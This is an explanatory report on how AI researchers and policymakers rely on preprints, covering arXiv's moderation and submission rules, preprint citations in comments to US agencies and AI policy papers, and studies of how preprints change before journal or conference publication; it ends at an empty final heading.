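# Preprints and prestige: how AI researchers and policymakers judge unreviewed research

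## What is a preprint, and who checks AI research before people rely on it?

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before, or without, formal peer review. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper, and a journal or conference uses their assessments to decide whether to publish it. The published version is the text that the journal or conference eventually issues, and it can differ from the preprint in anything from punctuation to the main result. Physicists adopted the practice of sharing preprints first. Before the web, they mailed paper copies of manuscripts to laboratory and university libraries around the world, according to Scientific American. In 1991, arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online repository, replaced those mailings. It now holds more than three million papers, mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics, and is the main place AI researchers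 share new work.

A journalist or a legislative aide can open a new arXiv paper the same day as the authors' closest colleagues. A paper's uptake, meaning how widely people read, cite, report or use it, can therefore grow for months before any review. Readers who cannot judge the content often rely on prestige, the standing of the author, university or company behind the paper.

### From posting to published version

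Suppose a university group finishes a paper on language models in early May and uploads it to arXiv. If nobody at arXiv objects, the paper appears within a day or two, with names and affiliations on the first page. A week later the group sends an anonymous copy to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Machine learning research is published mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, rather than in journals as in most sciences. In 2025, a typical year, NeurIPS took full papers in mid-May, returned reviews in late July, and gave authors about two weeks to respond to the reviewers. Decisions came in mid-September, four months after submission. Successful authors submitted a final "camera-ready" version in October and presented the work in December.

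NeurIPS uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Usually three or four reviewers read each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reports and recommends a decision. Reviewers work mostly from the text and seldom rerun experiments. Separate panels often disagree about the same paper. Anonymity is only partial because authors may keep a preprint with their names on it online during review. NeurIPS asks reviewers not to look for it, but those who follow the field may have already seen it.

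If NeurIPS rejects the paper, the group can try again almost at once. In 2025 the deadline for ICLR, another of the main conferences, fell within a week of the NeurIPS decisions, and ICLR announced its own decisions the following January. A paper accepted on that second attempt had by then been public for eight months. The ACL, the computational linguists' association, separates reviewing from acceptance. Authors get reviews first, then have six months to commit the reviewed paper to a conference without another round of review. After that, they have to resubmit it as a new paper.

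The group doesn't have to do any of this. It can leave the preprint on arXiv indefinitely or replace it with a corrected version at any time. Once arXiv has announced a paper, the paper is part of the permanent record, and arXiv does not remove it just because the authors change their minds.

### What arXiv's moderators look at

arXiv does screen what it posts. Moderation is its check that a submission is on topic and of scholarly form. Several hundred volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects do the work, and according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators* they make "quick checks". A moderator who finds a submission acceptable does nothing, and the paper goes up. The default, in other words, is to post.

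Moderators can decline a course project, a research proposal, a paper with no original research, or a paper so badly prepared that it would need heavy revision. They can also decline plagiarised or falsified work, if they notice it. They do not test whether the results are right, and they give authors no feedback. In *Moderating principles* (2022), a volunteer who had moderated arXiv's language-processing papers for 22 years described "essentially no quality control". The moderator was not complaining, because they thought the purpose of a preprint repository was open distribution.

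Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology, argues persuasively that arXiv stayed readable for three decades because its filter worked less as peer review than as "career review". In a small field, an experienced moderator could quickly tell whether an author knew the literature. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong, with no sign that its author knew the existing replies, was easy to spot. This worked because producing something that looked like a professional paper used to take professional training, but now anyone can do it with a language model.

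arXiv's other check is endorsement, which concerns the person more than the paper. A newcomer to a section of arXiv needs an established author there to vouch for them. The endorser must have submitted papers in the area between three months and five years earlier, and should either know the newcomer or see the paper. arXiv asks endorsers to refuse people who do not know the basic facts of the field, but does not expect them to read the paper in detail or verify it. Martin Monperrus, who receives many endorsement requests, publishes his own three-step protocol, which starts with a verified LinkedIn profile. arXiv keeps endorsements private, so readers cannot see who endorsed an author.

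### The rules since October 2025

These checks were designed for far fewer submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions averaged about 1,300 a day, including weekends, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years.

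arXiv has responded with a run of restrictions. The first came on 31 October 2025, in a post titled *Attention Authors*, and covered only computer science. Authors of review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) must now show that a journal or conference has already accepted the work after peer review. arXiv presented this as firmer enforcement of an old policy. As 404 Media reported, it had never formally welcomed such papers but had let some through when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. By the autumn of 2025 it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month.

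On 21 January 2026, arXiv tightened its endorsement rules for new submitters. Previously, a first-time submitter needed only an email address at a reputable university or research institute (Library Learning Space, 2026). Now newcomers need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, while people who have already posted in that section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions. On 11 February, arXiv also began requiring every paper to be in English or include a full English translation, and Physics Today (2026) reported record protest from scientists over this rule.

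The one-year suspension followed in May 2026. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that it requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Authors may use a language model if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result, but failing to check the output is an offence. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints, and it normally holds all co-authors responsible.

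Accounts differ on how suspended authors can return to arXiv. AlternativeTo, a software news site, reported in its story on the announcement that they would need peer-reviewed acceptance for every submission after the suspension. Sigurðsson later described a milder rule, under which arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases" and typically drops the condition after three such papers.

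Invented references are common. A study whose co-authors include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, counted nearly 150,000 of them in posted papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. But they are easy to remove, and this rule would not catch an author who deletes them and keeps an invented result. Sigurðsson also concedes that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because users adapt to them.

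Then, on 1 October 2026, arXiv limited authors in every subject to two new submissions per calendar month and three active at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers, which used up moderators' time and could delay good papers "for days or weeks". Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, replies that the pace at which science enters the record now depends on volunteers' spare time, and points out that rejected submissions count towards an author's two.

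Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported another record in October, with 42,152 submissions. One month is limited evidence of the cap's effect, but the number of authors may be growing too, in which case a limit per author would do little.

### Which papers the survey rule stops

arXiv published no data with the October 2025 rule, and Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to supply some. They used a language model to sort about 138,000 computer science papers, posted between 2020 and 2025, into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and everything else. The model saw only titles and abstracts. That sounds crude, but a contact inside arXiv had told them that arXiv's own first automatic filter works the same way, with a human moderator deciding on the papers it flags. Against hand-labelled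 examples the classifier scored 92% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

The rule affects some sections much more than others. Reviews made up 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society, which includes much of the work on AI ethics, law and education, compared with 15.8% in Artificial Intelligence, 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that Computers and Society could lose about half its papers. That is better read as an upper limit, because some of those papers had passed peer review and could still be posted with proof, and others would only be delayed. Still, a policy reader looking for an overview of a social question about AI is more likely to notice the rule than an engineer is.

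Elazar and Antoniak also looked up each paper's subject in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and the subject with the most reviews was "Safety Research", at 59.7%. OpenAlex places this heading in the social sciences, and it does not mean AI safety. Computer science papers under it probably deal mostly with the ethics and social effects of AI. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses "AI safety" in its usual sense of technical research on unintended behaviour in AI systems. For technical safety papers, the 5.7% and 15.8% from the Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence sections are a closer guide, though still a rough one.

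Elazar and Antoniak's main objection is about volume. A commercial detector flagged 43.3% of computer science review papers from 2025 as AI-generated, compared with 23.3% of other papers. But there were so many more of the other papers that they included an estimated 26,801 AI-generated papers, compared with 4,783 among the reviews. These totals are probably too high because, like the percentages, they are based on abstracts. Of 430 papers whose abstracts the detector had flagged, it flagged only 58% when given the full text.

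The ratio suggests that the rule doesn't affect most AI-written papers. That is a weaker argument against the rule itself, because arXiv objected to the content of reviews as well as their authorship. It complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", whereas a research paper drafted with a language model may still report a real experiment.

Unreviewed surveys can still circulate despite the rule. Stanford Libraries responded to it by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their surveys and position papers in the university's repository, which immediately gives each one a permanent identifier.

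### Documents outside journals and conferences

Much of what policy readers see is grey literature, the librarians' term for reports, company documents, blog posts and working papers that organisations issue outside journals and conferences. Under its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv declines several forms of grey literature, including opinion pieces, presentation slides and proposals for future research, so these circulate elsewhere. AI policy documents draw on grey literature as well as preprints.

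The most consequential kind is probably the system card, a document that an AI company issues with a new model to describe the model's abilities, the risks the company tested for and the safeguards it added. The company runs most of the tests, writes the card and decides what to leave out. It may invite outside testers, but it usually controls how much of their work appears. Some system cards are also on arXiv, where they are hard to tell from research papers. Elazar and Antoniak's reference list, for example, includes OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o and gpt-oss, each with many authors, a year and a preprint number, like the conference papers around them.

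Companies also publish research on their own web pages. These pages can report serious experiments, sometimes with a longer technical paper attached, but the company can edit or delete a page without leaving the version history that arXiv keeps.

AI safety researchers often post results and arguments on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Criticism there is public and can come within hours, sometimes from the person most qualified to give it. A post may also get no criticism, since nobody is responsible for checking it. Some researchers in the field want more formal review. *The Alignment Journal* used a forum post to announce its first senior editorial board, whose eight editors have authority over all its scholarly decisions.

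Think-tank reports are closer to academic work, and many think tanks ask outside experts to comment on a draft. But the think tank picks those experts, and readers rarely see their comments. A report may also rely on peer-reviewed studies, preprints or both, and its footnotes do not always show which are which.

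## How much do AI policy debates rely on unreviewed research?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked up the papers cited in written comments on AI to US federal agencies, one by one, to find out how many had passed peer review. The comments came from companies, universities, campaign groups and private citizens. When an agency proposes a rule, it generally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also put out requests for information, sometimes long before they have a rule in mind. Each proposal or request has its own public file, called a docket.

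### Preprints in comments to US agencies

The study covered 40 dockets from ten agencies, which had received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues excluded the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left 2,664 comments, so the results describe people who wrote at least two pages.

A language model extracted the citations. The researchers then looked up each research article in catalogues such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and recorded its status on the day the comment was submitted. A paper cited in June counts as a preprint even if it appeared at a conference that December. This is the right rule here because it records the paper's status when the agency received the comment. The researchers checked 180 papers by hand and found that they had coded 169 correctly.

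On this count, 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles (41.9%) went to preprints. These citations covered 921 distinct preprints, 401 of which (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues expected a higher rate for computer science and attributed the shortfall mostly to timing, since many of the preprints were recent. The share of citations that went to preprints later published in peer-reviewed venues may differ from 43.5%, because some preprints are cited in many comments and others in only one.

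The 41.9% is also inexact, because the researchers classified 5,364 citations as research but report a publication status for only 4,451. If the other 913 were all to reviewed papers, the preprint share would be 35%, and if they were all to preprints, it would be 52%. Neither extreme is likely, and "around 40%" is a fair reading. The number of dockets is uncertain too. The text gives 40, but one of the statistical models lists 26, possibly because some dockets had no comments left after the exclusions.

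Research articles made up only a fifth of what commenters cited. Of 26,540 citations, 14,403 were to websites, 5,095 to government sources and 1,678 to laws and court cases. Preprints made up about 7% of all citations and peer-reviewed papers about 10%, so most of the cited material would still be unreviewed if every preprint were removed. The websites include news stories, company blog posts and technical reports, and Tran and colleagues did not examine what most of them contained.

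### Who cites preprints, and whose

Preprints made up 26.4% of trade associations' research citations and 51.0% of civil society organisations'. This difference disappears in the statistical model because the raw percentages pool all the citations from each type of commenter, so an organisation with a long reference list counts for more than one with a short list. For example, nine campaign groups might each cite ten papers, four of them preprints, while a tenth cites 110 papers, 66 of them preprints. The pooled share would be 51%, although nine of the ten groups have a share of 40%.

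The model accounts for this by giving each organisation and each docket its own baseline and adjusting for comment length. After these adjustments, there was no detectable difference between types of commenter beyond the ordinary variation among organisations. There could still be a sizeable gap, however. The odds that a research citation from a government body went to a preprint were about half the odds for a business, with a 95% interval from a fifth of the business odds to slightly above them.

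Tran and colleagues cite a 2017 study of comments on US tobacco rules, in which opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest. Tran's team could not make the same comparison for AI because they did not record which side each commenter took.

Just over half of 779 commenters cited something from their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them, the top 5%, made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These 38 came from every type of commenter except government and private individuals: 13 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

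Those totals include links to an organisation's own web pages. For research articles alone, universities cited their own work most often, in 40.3% of cases, compared with 15.6% for businesses. But when businesses cited their own research to regulators, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities.

The business figure rests on 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints. The 95% interval of 55% to 72% treats those citations as independent, which they probably were not, since a few companies with large research arms could easily have supplied most of them. Tran and colleagues call the pattern a direction for further study, which seems right. Their discussion section also says that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", but in their table universities did so more than twice as often.

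These findings do not measure influence, because the researchers did not examine how commenters used a citation or whether any regulator acted on it. They mention Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that in roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency did not change the binding text.

### Academic papers on AI and policy

In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, for papers matching "AI" and "policy" and counted how many cited at least one arXiv preprint. Their figures cover scholarly articles, and they state that they did not study official policy documents.

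Share of papers on "AI" and "policy" that cite at least one arXiv preprint, from the yearly tables in Suh and colleagues:

| Region | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 31.4% | 28.5% | 43.6% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 12.5% | 24.7% | 41.3% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

The percentages in the same paper's text often differ from those in its tables. The text puts the US share for 2018 at about 10.5%, the South Korean share for 2020 at 33.3% and the European share for 2024 at 48.1%. The tables are more reliable because they include the counts behind the percentages. Suh and colleagues describe the rise to 48.1% as a consistent embrace of preprints, but by their own counts (633 of 1,647 papers) the European share fell in 2024, as it did in the other two regions. The paper also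 gives the number of European records as both 6,165 and 6,615, while its yearly figures add up to 6,079.

The number of US papers citing arXiv rose from 545 to 580, so the fall in the American share from 50.4% to 37.8% doesn't mean that researchers turned away from it. The share fell because the total number of US papers on "AI" and "policy" grew faster, from 1,082 to 1,535. Many of the additional papers were probably in fields such as education or health, where citing arXiv is less common.

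The search terms are a bigger worry. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. A search for "AI" and "policy" will therefore pick up some reinforcement learning papers, which frequently cite arXiv and have nothing to do with government. Suh and colleagues describe no step to remove them. They also counted only arXiv, so they missed preprints on SSRN, a repository that law and social science scholars use heavily. The first error raises the measured reliance on preprints and the second lowers it, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

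### Why 41.9% and 50.4% don't measure the same thing

Tran and colleagues say that their 41.9% "tracks nearly identically" with a follow-up by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, which they say found that the citation of preprints in AI "policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. They have probably misdescribed the follow-up. Its title refers to preprints and citation trends over the same ten years and in nearly the same regions as the first paper, whose European figures run from 4.8% to 38.4%. If Suh and Byrne kept the first paper's method, their 40% is the share of scholarly papers that cite *any* preprint, and its closeness to 41.9% is a coincidence.

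The share of papers that cite at least one preprint can be much larger than the share of references that go to preprints. Suppose 2% of all references in a field go to preprints, scattered at random, and every paper has 40 references. The chance that a paper cites no preprint is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so about 55% of papers cite at least one. If 41.9% of references went to preprints, more than 99% of papers with only ten references would cite at least one.

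Preprint citations cluster in technical papers, so the preprint share of references behind the American 50.4% is probably well above 2%. It could still be a small fraction of 41.9%.

Suh's figures are best compared with those in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026), which also counts papers citing any preprint. It covers long-established journals across the sciences and six preprint servers. Nearly one in five journal articles cited at least one preprint in 2021, the peak year. The share that year among papers on "AI" and "policy" was 31% in Europe and 44% in the United States, so this literature seems to use preprints more than science in general, even allowing for the stray engineering papers.

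Miura and Sakata also found that a growing share of these citations goes to preprints that have not been published in a journal. One would expect the opposite, since authors can cite the journal version once it exists. Miura and Sakata tested whether the larger number of preprints, faster publishing or a few very famous preprints explained the change, and none did.

### Official documents

No one seems to have published a count of the preprints cited in governments' own AI documents. Suh and colleagues write that two US documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the *AI Risk Management Framework*, cite preprints, and that the EU relies mainly on reviewed work in its regulatory texts, but they give no numbers for either claim. International assessments such as the International AI Safety Report set their own rules about which sources writers may cite, but those rules don't show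 how many preprints the writers did cite.

The closest large study is *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected nearly 10,000 policy documents related to AI and more than 1.6 million links between those documents and research articles. Its main results do not separate preprints from reviewed papers, but it found that much of the influence of research is indirect, mainly through intergovernmental organisations. A government cites an international body's report, which in turn cites the research. A preprint can reach a ministry this way without appearing in the ministry's reference list, so even a careful count of official citations would miss some of the reliance.

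"Policy document" is also a broad label. Much research on this question uses Overton, which describes itself as the world's largest index of policy documents and includes reports from think tanks and campaign groups as well as governments. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), which examines Overton's references, describes such citations as a sign of attention from policymakers "or at least from authors of policy documents". A preprint share calculated from Overton would therefore combine the sources governments cite with those cited by think tanks and campaign groups.

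*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a review meant to inform governance, covers academic work on the harms of large general-purpose models. Its structured search found mostly preprints, some already heavily cited, and the review advises caution about their findings. Because the subject is so new, the review would have been rather thin without them.

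### Where AI safety research appears

People in the field generally assume that much AI safety research never goes through peer review. *AI safety* (2020), an early statistical survey, also noted that a considerable amount of interesting work came out on preprint servers at best, and otherwise in blogs and their comment threads. But it did not count this work, and later catalogues don't provide a count either, because each starts from a particular kind of outlet.

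Riedel and Deibel built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. It held about 360 conventionally formatted items that safety-focused organisations produced between 2016 and 2020, and about 570 others, including blog posts and older work. They tried to be complete only for the first group, so the ratio between the two is weak evidence about the field.

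*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers found the papers on the companies' websites and on arXiv, where this work probably first appears. They excluded research that the companies had made public in other forms, which is the least likely to be formally reviewed.

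*i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a forum post, describes a larger catalogue that began with about 350 papers. Its compiler gathered about 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out about 3,000 as safety research. The compiler warns that the catalogue underrepresents blog posts and other work that isn't on arXiv.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) measures how much of the reviewed literature concerns safety, using 69,290 papers accepted at ten major venues between 2020 and 2025. It does not measure how much safety research gets reviewed.

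Restricting the search to reviewed work also changes what the field seems to be about. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers from a November 2023 search. They acknowledge that safety research often appears first on arXiv and that they left out forums such as LessWrong. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group covered noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent would accept correction from its operators.

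An official who read only this literature would think of AI safety mostly as a branch of reliability engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would say that this is partly true, and that their point is the continuity with older safety engineering. But some of this impression comes from their search terms. They looked for any AI paper with a word beginning "robust" in its title, abstract or keywords, which brings in a lot of ordinary statistics.

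Work that skips peer review could still get other outside checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Only one person coded the papers, and Navaie did not report where they had appeared. A sample of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

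## How often do preprints change, get withdrawn or never get published?

Of the 921 preprints that commenters cited to US agencies, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Researchers know much more about preprints that reach a journal than about those that don't, and most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine. In those fields, a preprint that reaches a journal usually keeps its main conclusion.

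### Matching a preprint with its published version

To study how preprints change, researchers build preprint-publication pairs by matching preprints with their published versions. The easiest way is to follow existing links. arXiv lets authors add the published version's DOI, a permanent identifier for a scholarly work, to the preprint's record, but many never do. Klein, Farb and colleagues (2018) downloaded about a million arXiv records for *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* and found that 44.5% had a DOI for the published version.

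When no link connects a preprint to its published version, a program has to compare titles and authors. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, does this automatically, but it can miss a publication if the authors change the title and don't report it. Nicholson, Rubinetti and colleagues (2022), in *Examining linguistic shifts between preprints and publications*, looked for these missed pairs. They represented each paper as a list of 300 numbers based on its words, so that papers with similar vocabulary had similar lists, and checked 200 possible matches by hand. About 98% of the closer half were correct. In all, 1,542 pairs were that close, so bioRxiv had probably missed the publication of around 1,500 preprints.

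Matching programs also pair some preprints with the wrong papers. Akbaritabar, Stephen and Squazzoni (2021), in *A study of referencing changes in preprint-publication pairs across multiple fields*, put together 6,024 pairs, partly by accepting titles that were more than 80% similar. They checked 125 of the pairs by hand and found that 12 were two different papers.

The missed pairs are probably the bigger problem, because matching by title tends to miss the papers that changed most. Authors who rework a paper heavily are more likely to give it a new title.

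### What text comparison can detect

Klein and colleagues wanted to know what publishers add to a paper in return for library subscriptions. They compared 12,202 arXiv preprints with their journal versions, using five measures that run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). One counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Another, which they trusted more for long texts, compares how often each significant word occurs. Two others check only which characters appear in each text, a weak test because almost any two papers in English use the same alphabet.

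On the word-count measure, 80% of the papers' main texts scored above 0.9. On the edit measure, 34% scored above 0.9 and another 51% scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Klein and colleagues concluded that most published papers were largely indistinguishable from their preprints.

That finding is mainly about physics. One journal, *Physics Letters B*, supplied 7,143 of the 12,202 pairs, and the sample contains very little computer science. Klein's team used the latest arXiv version of each paper, and 58% of the papers had more than one. Authors can post a revision after reading the reviewers' reports but before publication, so some of these "preprints" probably already included changes prompted by reviewers. When the team used the first version instead, the share of main texts scoring above 0.9 on the edit measure fell by 14.7 points, to about 19%. The word-count scores barely changed, which suggests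 a good deal of rewriting without much change in subject matter.

In biology, 62% of main texts scored above 0.9 on the word-count measure, somewhat fewer than in the arXiv sample. Klein and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to formatting habits. Nicholson and colleagues compared 17,952 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions to find words that became more or less common. Most of the changes involved typesetting and journal style, along with more mentions of supplementary files. Reference lists also changed little. Across several fields, Akbaritabar and colleagues found that 90% of references stayed the same and 8% were new.

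None of these methods can detect whether a paper's meaning has changed. If an author adds "not" to the main conclusion of a 1,500-character abstract, the text grows by only four characters, counting the space, and the edit measure gives the two versions a similarity of 0.999. Moving a paragraph from the end of the abstract to the beginning would lower the score far more without changing the meaning.

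### When the conclusions change

For *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) had four annotators compare the abstracts of biomedical preprints with their published versions. The preprints came from bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, and had reached a journal by the end of April 2020. After exclusions, 184 pairs remained, 87 on COVID-19 and 97 on other subjects. The annotators marked each change in meaning and graded its effect on the paper's main conclusions. Grade 1 meant that the change slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion, grade 2 that it was a discrete change in a conclusion, and grade 3 that the published version contradicted the preprint.

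The team classed changes of grade 2 or 3 as major and found them in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others. Only one of the 184 published papers contradicted its preprint. There was no meaningful change in 24.1% of COVID-19 abstracts and 36.1% of the others, and more than half of all abstracts had only minor changes.

The 7.2% represents seven papers out of 97, so it is imprecise. A 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 14%.

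Brierley's team also compared the figures and found that the average number of panels and tables hardly changed, but authors had added or removed significant content in about 23% of the pairs. The annotators' grades agreed only loosely with software that measured changes in the text. Some heavily rewritten abstracts still meant the same thing, while some with a major change differed by only a few words.

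These changes can't all be credited to peer review. Brierley and colleagues cite a survey of bioRxiv authors in which 86% had posted their preprint before receiving reviews from their first-choice journal. The others had already seen some reviews, and any author may revise a paper after comments from colleagues or further thought.

Brierley's own paper also changed between preprint and journal. The preprint's abstract, reproduced by Price (2021) in *New Preprint*, a notice for librarians, gave the rates of major change as 6% and 15%. The journal version gives 7.2% and 17.2%. The conclusion is the same, and the team's annotators would probably have graded the difference as minor. But the title, which had begun "Preprints in Motion", changed too, and the first author changed from Jessica Polka to Liam Brierley, so a program matching papers by title and first author would have missed the pair.

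Other health studies give higher or lower rates, depending largely on what they count as a change:

- *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* looked at sample sizes. Of 535 clinical pairs that reported one in both versions, 86.4% gave exactly the same number.
- Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, looked at randomised COVID-19 trials. In 81 pairs, every outcome that both versions reported agreed. In one trial the direction of an effect reversed, but no trial's conclusions changed.
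- *An evaluation of the preprints* covered 60 pairs from the 2022 mpox emergency, and 73% of them had a change in at least one aspect of the methods. In 42% the published abstract highlighted different results, usually because the authors had added some.

*Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, a living (continually updated) review that Malički, Jerončić and colleagues presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, covers 67 studies, 31 of which compare preprints with journal versions. Titles, author lists, conflict-of-interest statements and numerical results changed most often, and conclusions changed least often. Because titles change, studies that match preprints to journal versions by title can miss pairs.

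Zoghbi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of preprints and their corresponding peer-reviewed publications in the health field*, reviewed 40 studies and concluded that content, outcomes and conclusions stayed largely the same between preprint and publication. Published versions reported funding and conflicts of interest better. The two reviews probably share many of their studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

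Neither review provides much evidence about AI preprints. Of the 67 studies in the living review, 43 looked only at health research and four at the physical sciences, and the breakdown by field has no category for computer science. None of the comparisons above graded the conclusions of machine learning papers.

### How many preprints reach a journal or conference

Zoghbi and colleagues estimated from 33 studies that 42% of health preprints are eventually published. The middle half of those studies ranged from 22% to 67%, and much of that spread probably comes from how long each team waited before checking. Brierley's team checked within months of posting and found journal versions for only 3% to 4% of preprints. Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues (2023), in *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, found that 48.9% of 329 preprints on disease prevention had been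 published within 12 months. In the medRxiv comparison, 77.0% of 1,399 preprints had been published within two years.

In the studies that Zoghbi and colleagues reviewed, researchers stopped looking for published versions a median of 11.5 months after they stopped collecting preprints, so the 42% figure underestimates the share of health preprints that are ever published. Missed links between preprints and their published versions lower the other estimates too. For this reason, *PreprintToPaper dataset* sorts its more than 145,000 bioRxiv preprints into three groups: published, preprint only, and a "Gray Zone" of possible matches.

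The largest count for computer science, *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023), searched for published versions of 141,961 preprints posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. arXiv's own records listed a published version for 28.7%. A search of two large catalogues for the same title and first author found another 37.0%. The team then trained a language model to recognise when two titles belonged to the same paper, which found another 11.4% published under new titles. In total, the team found published versions of 77.1% and could not trace the rest.

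The 11.4% is the least certain part of that total, because the model was right on only 78% of test pairs. A more serious problem is that Lin and colleagues counted everything on arXiv as a preprint, including papers uploaded after publication. Almost all of those would count as published, which raises the rate. The team also accepted any peer-reviewed venue, including book chapters, so the 77.1% covers more than papers that passed review at leading conferences.

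The publication rate fell over the decade. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth in preprints, but they collected their data in 2019, which also left the newest papers only about two years to be published. The field has also changed since then. In Lin's sample, Information Theory had more than twice as many preprints as Machine Learning.

There seems to be no later count on this scale for machine learning. The 43.5% figure for preprints cited to US agencies is more recent and closer to this report's subject, but it covers only papers that someone chose to cite.

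Lin's team also found that preprints with public code were published only slightly more often than the whole sample (79.7% against 77.1%). The team calls the 79.7% rate "strong evidence" of a link between sharing code and acceptance, but the link looks weak.

### Papers that drop out of the count

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. Every comparison of preprints with their published versions is open to it, because preprints that were never published are left out. Brierley and colleagues' sample was especially selective. The COVID-19 papers had gone from posting to publication in a median of 19 days, and the others in a median of 101. Brierley and colleagues acknowledge that papers published so quickly may not be typical.

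Suppose 100 health preprints go online, and researchers trace 42 of them to publication, the rate that Zoghbi and colleagues report. If 7.2% of those 42 change a main conclusion, the rate for Brierley's non-COVID papers, then:

- about 3 are known to have changed;
- about 39 are known to be stable;
- 58 are unknown.

"Stable" here includes papers with minor changes. The 7.2% applies only to the 42 that were published, not to all 100. The figure for all 100 would be 3% if none of the other 58 would have needed a major change in review, and 61% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published pairs can't narrow the range.

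The two rates come from different samples, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. The 42% comes from 33 studies, and most of the searches in Zoghbi's review began in January 2020, so pandemic research weighs heavily in that figure. The 7.2% comes from 97 papers on other subjects. Using the medRxiv comparison's 77% instead of 42%, about 6 of every 100 preprints would have changed, 71 would be stable and 23 would be unknown. Waiting longer shrinks the unknown group, but we still wouldn't know about the preprints left in it.

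The same bias affects a result that got attention in 2026. Nature's *Think preprints are unreliable?* reported on an analysis of 70,000 biomedical studies, in which papers first posted as preprints were retracted about half as often as other papers. Ruslan Rust, a neuroscientist who wanted to test the idea that preprints are unreliable, found this reassuring, but other scientists urged caution. Only a published paper can be retracted, so the comparison leaves out every preprint that never reached a journal. Researchers who post early may also be more careful, or more confident in their results, than those who don't.

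### Why neither outcome settles whether a paper is right

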